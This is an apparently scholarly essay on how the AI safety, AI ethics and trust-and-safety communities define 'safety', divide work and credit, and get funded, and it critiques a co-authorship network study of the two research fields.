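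In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini make the fullest case for defining AI safety broadly. They propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI systems, a definition they call the Safety Conception. It includes work on biased algorithms, misinformation and breaches of privacy, as well as on the loss of control over a superintelligent machine.

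Many safety researchers would accept the definition if asked. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote several organisations whose official descriptions come close to it, but they object that the community professes one definition and works by another. Philosophers call the concept people believe they are applying a manifest concept, and the one they actually apply an operative concept.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini find two narrower concepts in use. The first, which they call the Catastrophic Conception, limits AI safety mainly to disasters that future systems might cause. The main stated reason for the AI Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers discuss their work, is that misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced. A 2024 paper by several prominent researchers defines "The AI Safety Problem" as a threat to humanity's survival or to its control of its own future.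 Even the Wikipedia article that begins with accidents and misuse then singles out existential risk.

The second is the Engineering Conception, which treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. Safety engineers identify the hazards in an aircraft or a chemical plant, estimate how likely each one is, and reduce them. This definition would exclude work because of its method rather than its subject. A philosopher who asks whether intelligent machines would tend to seek power and a lawyer who drafts a licensing scheme for large models are both trying to prevent harm, but their work would not count as AI safety because it isn't engineering.

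Harding and Kirk-Giannini choose among the three conceptions by asking what the concept of AI safety is for. One purpose is to explain why recognised safety research belongs together. They argue that the Catastrophic Conception does this badly, because most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models, using methods that suit many kinds of risk. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both kinds of text were in its training data, but a field limited to catastrophes would study only the bomb-making instructions.

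The other purpose is to reduce harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities, one organised around each definition. The first ranks projects and chooses experts only by how much harm they can help prevent. The other two first exclude some projects and experts, either because the harm is too small or too near, or because the method is not engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the first community would prevent the most harm. They add that a restricted field invites gatekeeping. Two papers might report the same experiment, and only the one that presented its results as a lesson about future systems would count as safety research. Companies could also talk about safety in the distant future while resisting rules for the products they sell now.

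In reply to the worry that work on catastrophes would be neglected, Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that it would lose only its automatic priority. The community would still put it first if it prevents more harm than other work, though both suspect that it does not.

Their argument about explanation is persuasive, but their argument about harm is weaker than it looks. A community that always picked the project that would prevent the most harm would do well almost by definition, but real communities have to guess which project that is. People who disagree about the chance of catastrophe will rank the same projects very differently. A separate field can protect work that a common ranking would neglect, whether on extinction or welfare fraud software.

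The Safety Conception also excludes, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves say, most research on whether power over AI is legitimate or on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, because such research does not aim to reduce harm. Safety research in their sense assumes that an outcome is harmful and that the harm can be measured. Ethics researchers often dispute both points, for example when they question whether fairness is measurable at all. In Abbott's terms, "harm" is an abstraction that could bring bias research into AI safety much as "disease" brought alcoholism into medicine. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want to open up the field and give ethics researchers a place in political discussions of it. But an ethics researcher could reasonably see this as a takeover, since the field would use her data but leave out some of the questions she studies.

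If everyone adopted the definition, one larger field would have full jurisdiction over harm from AI. The current arrangement is closer to a division of labour. Amodei and colleagues sketched this division in 2016, when they listed fairness and abuse as related problems that other people studied.

### Safety engineers were there first

Both sides of that division are newcomers compared with the people who make railways and reactors safe. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) compares how people now talk about AI safety with the meaning of "safety" in safety science, where it usually means freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. The word "unacceptable" matters because engineers can seldom remove a risk completely and have to judge how much to tolerate. International standards for electrical equipment and road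 vehicles rest on similar definitions.

The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" in 2016 for the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. One of his examples was bullying, which psychologists in the 1970s defined as aggression among children that was deliberate, repeated and aimed at someone weaker. The term later expanded vertically, to include milder behaviour such as unintentional or one-off acts, and horizontally, to include new kinds of behaviour such as shunning a colleague or abusing someone online.

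Fearnley and Habli find that the concept of AI safety has expanded horizontally, to new kinds of harm, and vertically, to less severe harm. The new kinds include systemic injustice, such as discrimination in lending, and existential risk. Harm to health used to mean death, injury or severe psychological damage, and now often includes anxiety or dependence on a chatbot. Fearnley and Habli think the main cause is that AI systems can do things older machines could not, and they decline to say whether the change is good or bad overall.

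They expect a wider concept to encourage more complete risk assessments. It may also improve safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The British nuclear industry developed the practice more than sixty years ago. When "safe" could mean many things, a company has to state which harms it has considered, for whom it has reduced them, and why it accepts the rest.

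The drawbacks of a broad definition of safety are overload and quarrels. After the 2023 summit, John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, complained that its declaration stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". In 2024 the journalist Reed Albergotti made a similar point by asking readers to imagine that the American agency that protects workers from injury also had to prevent discrimination and find new jobs for laid-off workers. Fearnley and Habli share some of this concern and warn that if everything is a safety issue, the word may lose its practical use.

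If AI safety began as safety engineering, existential risk is a later addition. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini trace the Catastrophic Conception back as far as the phrase "AI safety" itself, in which case existential risk was there from the beginning and the engineers' methods came later. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge in a footnote that they are tracking both a change over time and a move from safety in general to safety in AI. The two accounts can both be accurate, because the word "safety" and the phrase "AI safety" have different histories. The choice between them still affects who looks like an intruder, so each group has a reason to prefer the history that begins with itself.

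### One word that several groups can use

A vague word can also be useful. In 1989 the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer described how the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley worked with amateur collectors and professional zoologists, who used the same specimens, field notes and maps for very different purposes. They did not need to agree on what a specimen was for, as long as the collector recorded where and when he had found the animal. Star and Griesemer called such things boundary objects, which are flexible enough for each group to use in its own way and stable enough for all of them to recognise as the same thing. Groups leave a boundary object loosely defined in joint work, and each defines it more strictly for its own use.

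In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) argues that AI safety is a boundary object of this kind. His best example is the executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023. It dealt with civil rights, lost jobs, biological weapons and foreign companies that train models on American computers, all under the heading of safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Civil rights lawyers and biosecurity experts could both support it without agreeing on what safety meant. The order divided the work among departments, and the broad word "safety" made that division easier to agree on.

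Wang also warns that the phrase "catastrophic risk" and the comparison of American and Chinese competition over AI to a cold war serve particular commercial and political interests and cut debate short. Restrictions on chip exports to China, for instance, are mostly about rivalry between the two countries, but they become a safety measure once people fear that China might build a dangerous system first. Later critics of Star and Griesemer's idea of boundary objects had similar reservations. Isto Huvila, who studied archaeological reports, concluded that making a boundary object always involves some exercise of dominance, since somebody decides what goes into it.

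The comparison with Berkeley is imperfect because "safety" has no fixed core, whereas a stuffed squirrel stays the same while people disagree about it, and a record of where it died is either right or wrong. One group can therefore change what "safety" means for everybody. Harris's 2023 speech attempted this, and its examples also included a woman whose abusive partner threatened her with deepfake photographs. The meaning is also easiest to keep loose in a declaration or a wide-ranging order, while an organisation with a staff and a budget has to decide what it will test.

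### The law chooses a meaning

Wang compares two American documents that defined safety differently. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, whose first principle was "safe and effective systems", recommended independent audits and limits on the use of data, and counted discrimination among the harms to prevent. California's bill SB 1047 (2024) dealt with models that might cause mass casualties or very large financial losses. Wang points out that a model could meet either standard and fail the other. The Blueprint was not binding. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, but a year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that kept the narrow focus on catastrophic risk and requires the largest developers to publish their plans for dealing with it.

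Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative systems that cause physical or psychological harm. Fearnley and Habli give it as an example of vertical creep.

The British government at first defined AI safety broadly. In 2023, before the government set up its AI Safety Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation that studies the social effects of data and AI, urged it to adopt a broad definition. The government's discussion paper for the Bletchley summit divided the risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control, and counted bias and labour market disruption as societal harms. According to Fearnley and Habli, the AI Safety Institute included biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the "safety-relevant properties" of a system.

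On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It named chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the serious risks, and set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office. Kyle said the institute's work would stay the same. This was partly true, since most of its testing had always concerned dangerous capabilities, but the government had explicitly removed a subject that the institute had earlier called relevant to safety.

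The new name fits a distinction that Strohmayer and colleagues made in 2022, in work on the safety of people at risk. They defined security as protection from deliberate threats, such as an attacker, and safety as protection from situations likely to cause harm, such as a toxic workplace. Discrimination by a lending program is rarely deliberate, so it falls outside security in this sense. Accidental loss of control does too, but the institute kept it in scope, and in July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research that began with about £15 million. The institute also kept some societal subjects, and continued to study how well AI can persuade people and how many of them turn to it for emotional support.

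Of the three communities, ethics researchers lost the most from the change. Discrimination remained with the Information Commissioner and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforce data protection and equality law. This is formally a division of labour, but it is hard to call it an equal one. The regulators have legal powers that the institute lacks, while the institute has had early access to unreleased models from leading companies. Platform integrity staff gained no formal role, although they have long worked on two of the crimes in the announcement, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government gave the new work on those crimes to a team shared with the ministry in charge of policing.

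The American change went further. The United States had created its own AI Safety Institute in late 2023, and President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office in January 2025. In March, Wired reported that the institute's parent agency had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from its instructions to partner researchers and added a request to reduce "ideological bias". On 3 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In his statement, which did not mention fairness or civil rights, he assigned it what he called demonstrable risks, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, as well as hidden flaws in foreign AI systems. He also told the centre to resist burdensome regulation of American technology abroad.

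In July the administration's AI Action Plan recommended deleting references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's framework for managing AI risk. It also called for research on AI control and interpretability (how a model's internal workings produce its output). So some of the safety community's technical work survived, though the administration had dropped the community's name for it. Safety researchers' position is closest to the settlement called subordination, because they supply testing methods while national security and trade officials decide what to test for. Ethics researchers had no settlement with the new centre.

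Other governments moved in a similar direction. In December 2025 the international group of AI safety institutes, formed in 2024, took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. A divided group can agree on the word "measurement" more easily because it does not specify the purpose of measuring.

Abbott usually treated the state as an audience that professions try to win over. In these cases the state changed the claim itself. Neither safety nor ethics researchers had led a campaign for the word "security", so the renamings were not a victory of one community over the other. They do show that a settlement in public opinion offers little protection when a new government takes over.

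### Who does what inside the companies

Companies divide the work in ways that outsiders rarely see. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) describes a common division between "responsible AI" teams, which work upstream on a system's design and training, and trust and safety teams, which work on operations once people are using it. Four of the paper's five authors worked at Google. The boundary is blurred in practice because many trust and safety jobs resemble responsible AI jobs, and trust and safety teams now try to influence a product's design before anyone has misused it.

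Kelley and colleagues include fairness and transparency, which are ethics subjects, under "responsible AI". They also include sycophancy, jailbreaking and the misinterpretation of goals, which most members of the AI safety community would call alignment or robustness. At other companies, a separate alignment team has handled those problems. OpenAI set one up in July 2023 to work on controlling systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Anthropic has alignment researchers as well as a Safeguards team, which enforces the rules on how people may use its models and resembles a trust and safety department. The same fault in a model can therefore belong to a responsible AI, alignment or safeguards team, depending on which company built the model.

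These jurisdictions last only as long as the employer wants them to. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, after both leaders had resigned. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in early 2023 but kept a central Office of Responsible AI. Meta broke up its responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the members to groups that build generative AI products. A doctor who leaves a hospital is still a doctor, and the hospital must find another one to do her work, but no law requires an AI company to replace an alignment researcher or an ethicist.

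Kelley and colleagues also asked integrity experts how generative AI was affecting their field. They held six-hour workshops in Asia, Europe and North America with 43 experts from industry, civil society and universities. The experts covered child safety, election integrity, hate and harassment, scams, and violent extremism. Experts in all five fields thought AI was helping both attackers and defenders. It made harmful material quicker and easier to produce, but it could help staff detect that material, run investigations and spare moderators some of the worst images. The experts expected attackers to gain first and defenders to catch up later.

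Work against child sexual abuse shows why the first stage is hard on integrity staff. Platforms have long relied on hashes, digital fingerprints that let software recognise a known image when it is uploaded again. This worked reasonably well while the same few hundred thousand images kept circulating. In 2024 the American clearinghouse for reports of this abuse received more than 20 million reports. A newly generated image has no hash on file, so a model that can make any number of new images undermines the platforms' main tool. Abbott expected contests to begin when a new technology weakens an occupation's control over its work.

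Integrity staff can still diagnose this abuse better than anyone else, but part of the treatment now falls to the people who choose the training data and build the safeguards. Unless the company gives integrity staff authority over those choices, they have what Abbott called advisory jurisdiction, his weakest form of control. They can warn the developers, much as Mehta and colleagues proposed in 2023. The workshops are good evidence of how experienced people understand the problem, but not of how often a company takes such advice.

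Executives make the final decision on release, and companies also do much to define safety in public. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) examines 75 safety documents from three makers of general-purpose chatbots. It uses critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how language creates authority and assigns blame. The documents spread responsibility for safety among companies, users and governments, but left it unclear who must answer when something goes wrong. They described governance mainly as internal committees, along with calls for regulation on selected points. The companies described risk as broad and urgent, and presented constant monitoring, attack testing and gradual release as the answer. De and colleagues conclude that this language makes companies look like responsible stewards while limiting outside oversight.

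De and colleagues began from a view of safety that covered inclusion, equal access and accountability, so documents with a narrower view were likely to fall short. Public statements are also poor evidence of what a company does, since a vague sentence about accountability could come from a company with a strict internal rule or with none. Still, the documents are a fair record of what the companies claim, which in Abbott's terms is close to full jurisdiction. The companies invite users, researchers and governments to take part, but keep the decision to release a model for themselves.

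Jappe and colleagues found a comparable outcome in citation analysis. Since 1972, researchers have proposed at least 169 ways to measure a scientist's influence by counting citations. They never formed a community coherent enough to tell universities which measures to trust, and organisations on the edge of the field contributed as many new measures as those at its centre. Commercial database companies instead set the standard for excellent research by choosing which measures to display, without much challenge from the experts. The parallel with AI is inexact, because AI companies employ many of the leading experts. But it suggests that when experts cannot agree on what to measure, the company that owns the product may decide by default.

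### Red-teaming and content moderation

The three communities overlap most in red-teaming, a term borrowed from military exercises. Testers pose as ill-intentioned users and try to make an AI model misbehave. A tester may use the same method to ask for instructions to make a poison, which concerns the safety community, and for racist abuse, which concerns ethics researchers and integrity staff.

Red-teaming also resembles content moderation, in which people read or watch disturbing material all day and decide whether it breaks a rule. Tarleton Gillespie, Mary Gray and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, made this comparison in 2024 and urged computer scientists to study who does red-teaming, under what conditions and with what psychological harm, so that AI companies would not repeat the mistakes social media companies had made with moderators. In January 2023 Time had already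 reported that OpenAI used workers in Kenya, paid less than two dollars an hour, to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that a filter could learn to recognise them. Their employer, Sama, also moderated content for Facebook.

Companies also hire biologists and security specialists as red-teamers to test for weapons and cyberattacks, and these testers may help decide what counts as a dangerous answer. Contractors who test for hateful or sexual content more often follow written guidelines and mark each answer against a list. Like nurses who supply medicines under a protocol, they do the work while the people who wrote the rules hold intellectual jurisdiction. The more completely a company writes down the rules, the more easily it can give the task to a machine, much as libraries gave cataloguing to clerks. Since 2022, researchers have used language models to generate large numbers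 of attacks on other models.

Machines can try far more attacks than people can, and using them spares people from disturbing material. But a moderator who has spent ten years watching scammers change their stories knows some tricks that no guideline mentions. Under intellectual jurisdiction, her knowledge affects the model only if someone with authority over the guidelines recognises those tricks as a safety problem.

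## Credit: separate venues, rewards and co-authors

Even if the company adopts that moderator's tricks, her name will probably not appear anywhere, so she will have no way to prove to outsiders that she helped fix the fault. The engineer who worked with her and retrains the model can publish a paper about it, which may bring him a better job or a grant.

### How recognition becomes money

Credit is the recognition that brings an expert citations, jobs, money and an audience. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1968 that it accumulates. When a famous scientist and an unknown one do similar work, others notice and cite the famous one. Merton called this the Matthew effect, after the line in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. A decade later, in a book on a biology laboratory in California, Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar described a cycle in which scientists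 spend a grant on staff and equipment to produce data, publish papers based on the data, and gain recognition that helps them win the next grant.

Recognition helps a researcher win the next grant or job only if the person awarding it values that kind of recognition. An interview study of warehouse workers scheduled by an algorithm might win its author a job in a sociology department but count for little at an AI laboratory, where a widely read forum post about deceptive models could matter more. So two people can study the same failure for years and gain very little professionally by working together.

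A funder can also change its mind about what to value. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) describes how this happened with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, declined to recommend a grant to MIRI although he shared many of its views. He knew little about AI research, so he looked for endorsements from people who ought to know more, and found few. He also wanted to see "impressive achievements/affiliations". By 2015 Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It reversed the decision, mainly because his view of whether academic standing mattered had changed. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and an open letter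 from the Future of Life Institute had persuaded him that no academic field held the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the subject than Bostrom and MIRI's staff. Open Philanthropy went on to give MIRI $14 million.

### Conference papers, forum posts and confidential reports

Ethics researchers earn much of their credit from peer-reviewed papers at FAccT and AIES. In computer science, a paper at a selective conference counts as a full publication, so a young computer scientist can build a career on them. Lawyers, philosophers and sociologists often need journal articles or books instead, and FAccT lets authors present a paper without publishing it in the proceedings so they can still submit it to a journal. Peer review is slow, but it gives researchers a credential that a hiring committee can recognise without knowing them. Ethics researchers also gain attention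 when journalists or legislators take up their audits. Buolamwini, for example, testified before Congress in 2019, the year after *Gender Shades* was published.

The safety community relies less on universities. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, describes how it manages without them. Ahmed and colleagues treat effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk as a single "epistemic community", a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge. They examined the community's forums, career advice, research papers, forecasts and prizes to find the social, intellectual and organisational practices that hold it together.

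They begin with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds a sense of purpose in the group's debates, and takes a job building language models. In the evenings the student reads safety papers that members have posted on the community's forums, and no part of this career depends on an academic journal.

Many alignment researchers publish first on LessWrong, a discussion site, or on the more selective AI Alignment Forum. According to Transformer, writers must earn "significant trust" from existing members to join the Alignment Forum, for example by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong. A job in alignment research is not enough. The forum therefore has a form of peer review, but the reviewers are existing members who judge a person's whole record.

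AI safety researchers, like most machine learning researchers, post papers online before a journal or conference accepts them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, compared with three years in other fields. Adam Gleave, the founder of the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, said most people have already seen the big papers on Twitter by the time a conference begins, so researchers have less reason to submit them.

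Forecasters earn a reputation by being right, which anyone can check once the forecast date has passed. A forecast about events ten years away cannot earn credit this way for ten years. Until then, its author's reputation depends on whether other people find the reasoning persuasive.

**Prizes.** In 2022 the Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's grant-making body, offered prizes from $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that would inform its basic assumptions about the future of AI, or that a panel of proven forecasters found informative. FTX went bankrupt before the closing date, and the fund's staff resigned and added a note to the announcement saying the prizes would very probably never be paid. Entrants could only save their essays for a similar contest that Open Philanthropy was planning. Donors have continued to use prizes. Sourbut and Jacobson's *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs* announces a competition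 with about $200,000 in prizes for methods of using AI to build reliable collections of knowledge.

Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study other communities in depth. Their work explains how the safety community sustains itself, but it cannot show that this community is more closed, or more dependent on its patrons, than the ethics community. Researchers in other fields also recruit students through reading groups and give each other prizes.

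Safety researchers at AI companies have less freedom to earn public credit. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company reviewed publications through an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff, who commented mostly on how a paper would look. He said researchers avoided projects they did not expect to pass review. Companies may also approve good news more easily than bad. A former OpenAI researcher said claims about how good AI would become had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its drawbacks.

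Most integrity staff receive even less public credit. An investigator who uncovers a network of fake accounts reports it to her managers, since publishing the details would show the people behind the network how she caught them. Her greatest success may be an election in which nothing unusual happened, but she can hardly prove that her work was the reason. Her rewards are mainly promotions and the good opinion of colleagues, some of whom will later hire her at other companies. Since 2022, the Trust & Safety Professional Association has held TrustCon, a conference where practitioners can present what they are allowed to disclose. But much of what outsiders know about the work of Facebook's Civic Integrity team comes from documents that Haugen copied and released without the company's permission.

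### Who pays

Safety research outside companies depends heavily on one foundation, Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Taillandier and colleagues report that it gave more than $270 million to AI research with a safety focus between 2016 and 2023, including $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. This total is only a rough guide, because they attribute $211 million of it to a single research centre at Berkeley, which looks far too high for a university group. Soon after the name change, Transformer, a publication that gets most of its money from Coefficient, reported that the foundation had spent more than $205 million since January 2024 on groups preparing for transformative AI. That is about $100 million a year, though the category is probably wider than safety research. Transformer adds that American federal agencies have shown little interest in funding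 alignment research.

Ethics researchers get their funding from universities, companies and a different set of foundations. Gebru's institute, DAIR, opened in 2021 with $3.7 million from several donors, including the Ford and MacArthur foundations. In October 2025 ten foundations, including MacArthur, Ford and the Omidyar Network, promised $500 million over five years for a programme called Humanity AI. That is also $100 million a year, but the programme covers education, culture, work, democracy and security, so AI ethics research will receive only part of it.

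Integrity work costs far more than AI safety or AI ethics research. Facebook said in 2021 that it had spent more than $13 billion on safety and security since 2016, and that 40,000 people worked on them. Most of that work was running a service, such as reviewing posts and building software to detect abuse. Little of it led to publications, so the community with by far the largest budget has the least public credit. Comparing these sums as if three research fields were competing would be misleading, because money spent on moderation teams buys very different things from money spent on doctoral students.

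Money has changed how safety research affects academic careers. A computer science professor told Taillandier and colleagues, who did most of their interviews between 2016 and 2021, that he might work on safety if he were a better person, but he expected that doing so would lose him his funding and leave him able to support fewer students. By the time of Transformer's article, Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, was calling safety a "super, super hot topic". Applications to MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with safety researchers, had grown about twentyfold in three years.

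### Insiders on their own insularity

Some of the most detailed criticism of this system comes from people who benefit from it. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by FAR.AI, reports interviews conducted between March 2023 and February 2024 with 17 safety experts, who were asked what mistakes their community had made. Eight said it was too insular. Two of them thought safety researchers had been too quick to dismiss AI ethics on the grounds that extinction was infinitely more important. Gleave, one of the 17, said that both communities want more testing and independent audits, and that preventing a model from saying toxic things is a good test of whether anyone can align it. Two others wanted more contact with universities, two thought computer scientists undervalued other disciplines, and two complained about off-putting jargon such as "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability of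 catastrophe.

The interviewer counted a view only when somebody raised it, so eight is a minimum. But the sample was small, and everyone in it took existential risk at least somewhat seriously. Several respondents criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available.

Transformer's article reports similar complaints and explains why people put up with the problem. Alex Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for a small research team, said it was much easier to hire somebody he already knew. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, has hired researchers from leading AI companies and staff from grant-makers and career-advice groups connected with effective altruism. In such a network, a personal recommendation can replace years of publications. This saves time, which matters a great deal to people who expect superhuman AI within a few years, but good researchers outside the network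 have no obvious way to get noticed.

Insiders may also not know what others have already done. Specialists in natural language processing told *Transformer* that newcomers to interpretability research keep rediscovering existing methods because they rarely take part in mainstream conferences. When David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places, they said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write machine learning papers, and were too busy. Krueger and Gleave were also among the 17 people interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety*, so the two sources are less independent than they look.

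### Who writes papers with whom

Co-authorship measures the division better than complaints do, because it is a public record of people sharing credit. Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from the 2020 to 2025 proceedings of twelve conferences. Nine were large AI or language processing conferences. The others were FAccT, AIES and SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning.

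To find relevant papers, Roytburg and Miller drew up 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "disparate impact". In a trial on 225 hand-sorted papers, the keywords matched 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but also many papers that belonged to neither field. They then used a language model to screen the title and abstract of every matching paper and reject the irrelevant ones. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions; one agreed with 109 and the other with 113. The screening left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

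Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing its number of safety keywords by its total number of safety and ethics keywords. The 2,874 papers that scored 1 were "pure" safety, the 2,959 that scored 0 were "pure" ethics, and only 609 were mixed, with scores in between. They labeled authors in the same way, using the combined scores of each author's papers. For the network, Roytburg and Miller kept the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers and linked any two who had written a paper together.

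Their main result was that 83.1% of links in the network joined members of the same group, a measure called homophily. Of the links that involved a safety researcher, 73.5% led to another safety researcher, and the figure for ethics researchers was 68.2%.

Roytburg and Miller also measured how easily researchers could reach one another through chains of co-authors. Chains of at most five steps connected 16.9% of the possible pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher. For comparison, they kept the network the same and randomly reassigned the safety and ethics labels 1,000 times. On average, chains of at most five steps then connected 21.5% of the cross-group pairs.

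Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lay on 58.0% of the shortest chains between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. They conclude that the two fields are insular and that the connection between them depends on a few individuals.

### What the 83.1% counts

About half of the authors were mixed and so belonged to neither group, and the three homophily figures imply that the headline figure leaves out their links. Suppose there are 100 links and 17 of them join a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. The figure of 73.5% then implies about 47 links between two safety researchers, and the figure of 68.2% implies about 36 between two ethics researchers. Together with the 17 cross-group links, these add up to 100, which leaves none for mixed authors. The three figures cannot fit together in any other way, given that Roytburg and Miller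 count only safety–safety and ethics–ethics links as in-group.

Roytburg and Miller must have either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side. Leaving them out would have produced no cross-group links at all, because under their scoring rule a pure safety author has written only pure safety papers and a pure ethics author only pure ethics papers, so the two can never have written one together. Most likely, they put each mixed author on the side that supplied more of that author's keywords. If so, the 83.1% reflects which way authors lean, and it does not support Roytburg and Miller's description of four-fifths of collaborations as being between specialists who work exclusively in one field.

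Even so, researchers seem to work across the divide about a third as often as chance would predict. If the same links joined people at random, about 51% would fall within a group.

But some of that gap comes from the method, because the same papers create both the links and the labels. When two people write about reward hacking together, they share that paper's keywords, which push both towards the safety side. If each has only two papers, the joint one is half the evidence about them. Random labels do not correct for this, because they are unrelated to what anybody wrote. A fairer test would label the two authors in each pair by the papers they did not write together.

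The safety keyword list also contains "testing" and "validation", which could appear in almost any technical abstract, so some authors may count as mixed because they use ordinary scientific vocabulary.

### How hard it is to get across

The figures for chains of co-authors look different once the within-group pairs are included:

| Longest chain allowed | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
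|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At five steps, an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to reach a given safety researcher than a fellow ethics researcher, so the low cross-group figure partly reflects sparse connections among ethics researchers. At seven steps, the difference between cross-group pairs and the average within-group pair is no longer statistically significant.

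The comparison with 21.5% has a further problem. Randomly assigned labels should give cross-group pairs the same figure as the average pair. If the two groups are of similar size, the average of the five-step figures in the table is about 18%, not 21.5%. The random test probably included well-connected authors who were left out of the observed figure, so the real shortfall may be closer to one or two percentage points than to the reported 4.6. Roytburg and Miller released their code and data with the published version, so another researcher could settle both this and the treatment of mixed authors.

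The evidence that a few people are indispensable is weaker than it sounds. When group labels were assigned at random, the best-connected 1% still lay on 52.9% of the cross-group chains. Most of the concentration therefore arises because some people have a great many co-authors, as they do in most sciences. Roytburg and Miller also call the connection extremely fragile, because the share carried by the top 1% falls to zero after they remove the 100 best-connected authors. But those 100 include everyone in the top 1%, and the share also falls to zero with random labels.

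A different test supports them better. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors, homophily among the rest rose from 83.1% to 90.7%, which suggests that well-connected people account for more than their share of the work across the divide.

Their second network, which links papers that share an author, is less separated, with homophily of 71.2%. For safety papers alone, homophily was only 46.5%, so more than half of their links led to ethics papers. Many people who write a safety paper evidently also write an ethics paper, even if with different colleagues.

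These findings cover only people who publish at conferences. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints and had no data from forums, where the safety community awards much of its credit. A safety researcher who writes only for the Alignment Forum is missing from the network, and is probably less likely than most to have a co-author in ethics. The true separation could therefore be larger than they measured, even though some of their methods exaggerate it.

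### What each field writes about

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (March 2026) compared papers' topics instead of their co-authors. They counted the 1,770 papers from FAccT and AIES as ethics and the other 1,780, mostly from laboratories and individual researchers, as safety. Because they assigned fields by source, a FAccT paper on jailbreaking counted as ethics, whereas under Roytburg and Miller's keywords it would have counted at least partly as safety.

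Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh first used software to find words and topics that tend to occur together. From these they built lists of specific risks, 60 for ethics and 56 for safety, and revised them over three rounds. One of the two then read the title and abstract of every paper twice, in random order, and assigned up to three risks each time, first from the list for the paper's own field and then from both lists. The second reading shows where an ethics paper deals with a risk from the safety list, or the reverse. They did the same for remedies.

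One person did all the coding, so it is unknown how often a second coder would have disagreed. An abstract is also a poor guide to a long paper, since it may omit a whole section on bias or misuse. The lists are detailed enough to be useful, but small differences between categories mean little.

Some risks appeared almost only in ethics papers, including the effects of AI on climate and environmental inequality, data collection without consent, conflicts between different people's values, and algorithmic management, in which software assigns and supervises work. Safety papers were almost alone in covering AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves, groups of AI agents that collude, models whose written reasoning does not match how they reached an answer, and mesa-optimisation, in which training produces a model that pursues an objective of its own.

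Their remedies also differed. Ethics researchers often involved affected people in designing a system, which safety researchers almost never did. Safety researchers monitored models' written reasoning, a method Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not find in the ethics papers.

They also found seven kinds of risk that both fields studied, usually for different reasons:

| Shared risk | Main interest in ethics papers | Main interest in safety papers |
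|---|---|---|
| Systems nobody can explain | Explanations that people can understand and act on | Understanding, monitoring and controlling the model |
| Badly specified requirements | Misunderstandings between people and AI, and bias that emerges in use | Poor understanding of how the system works or should work |
| Unreliable benchmarks | Fair outcomes | Performance, misuse and dangerous capabilities |
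| Weak governance | Liability and accountability | Technical reliability from design to use |
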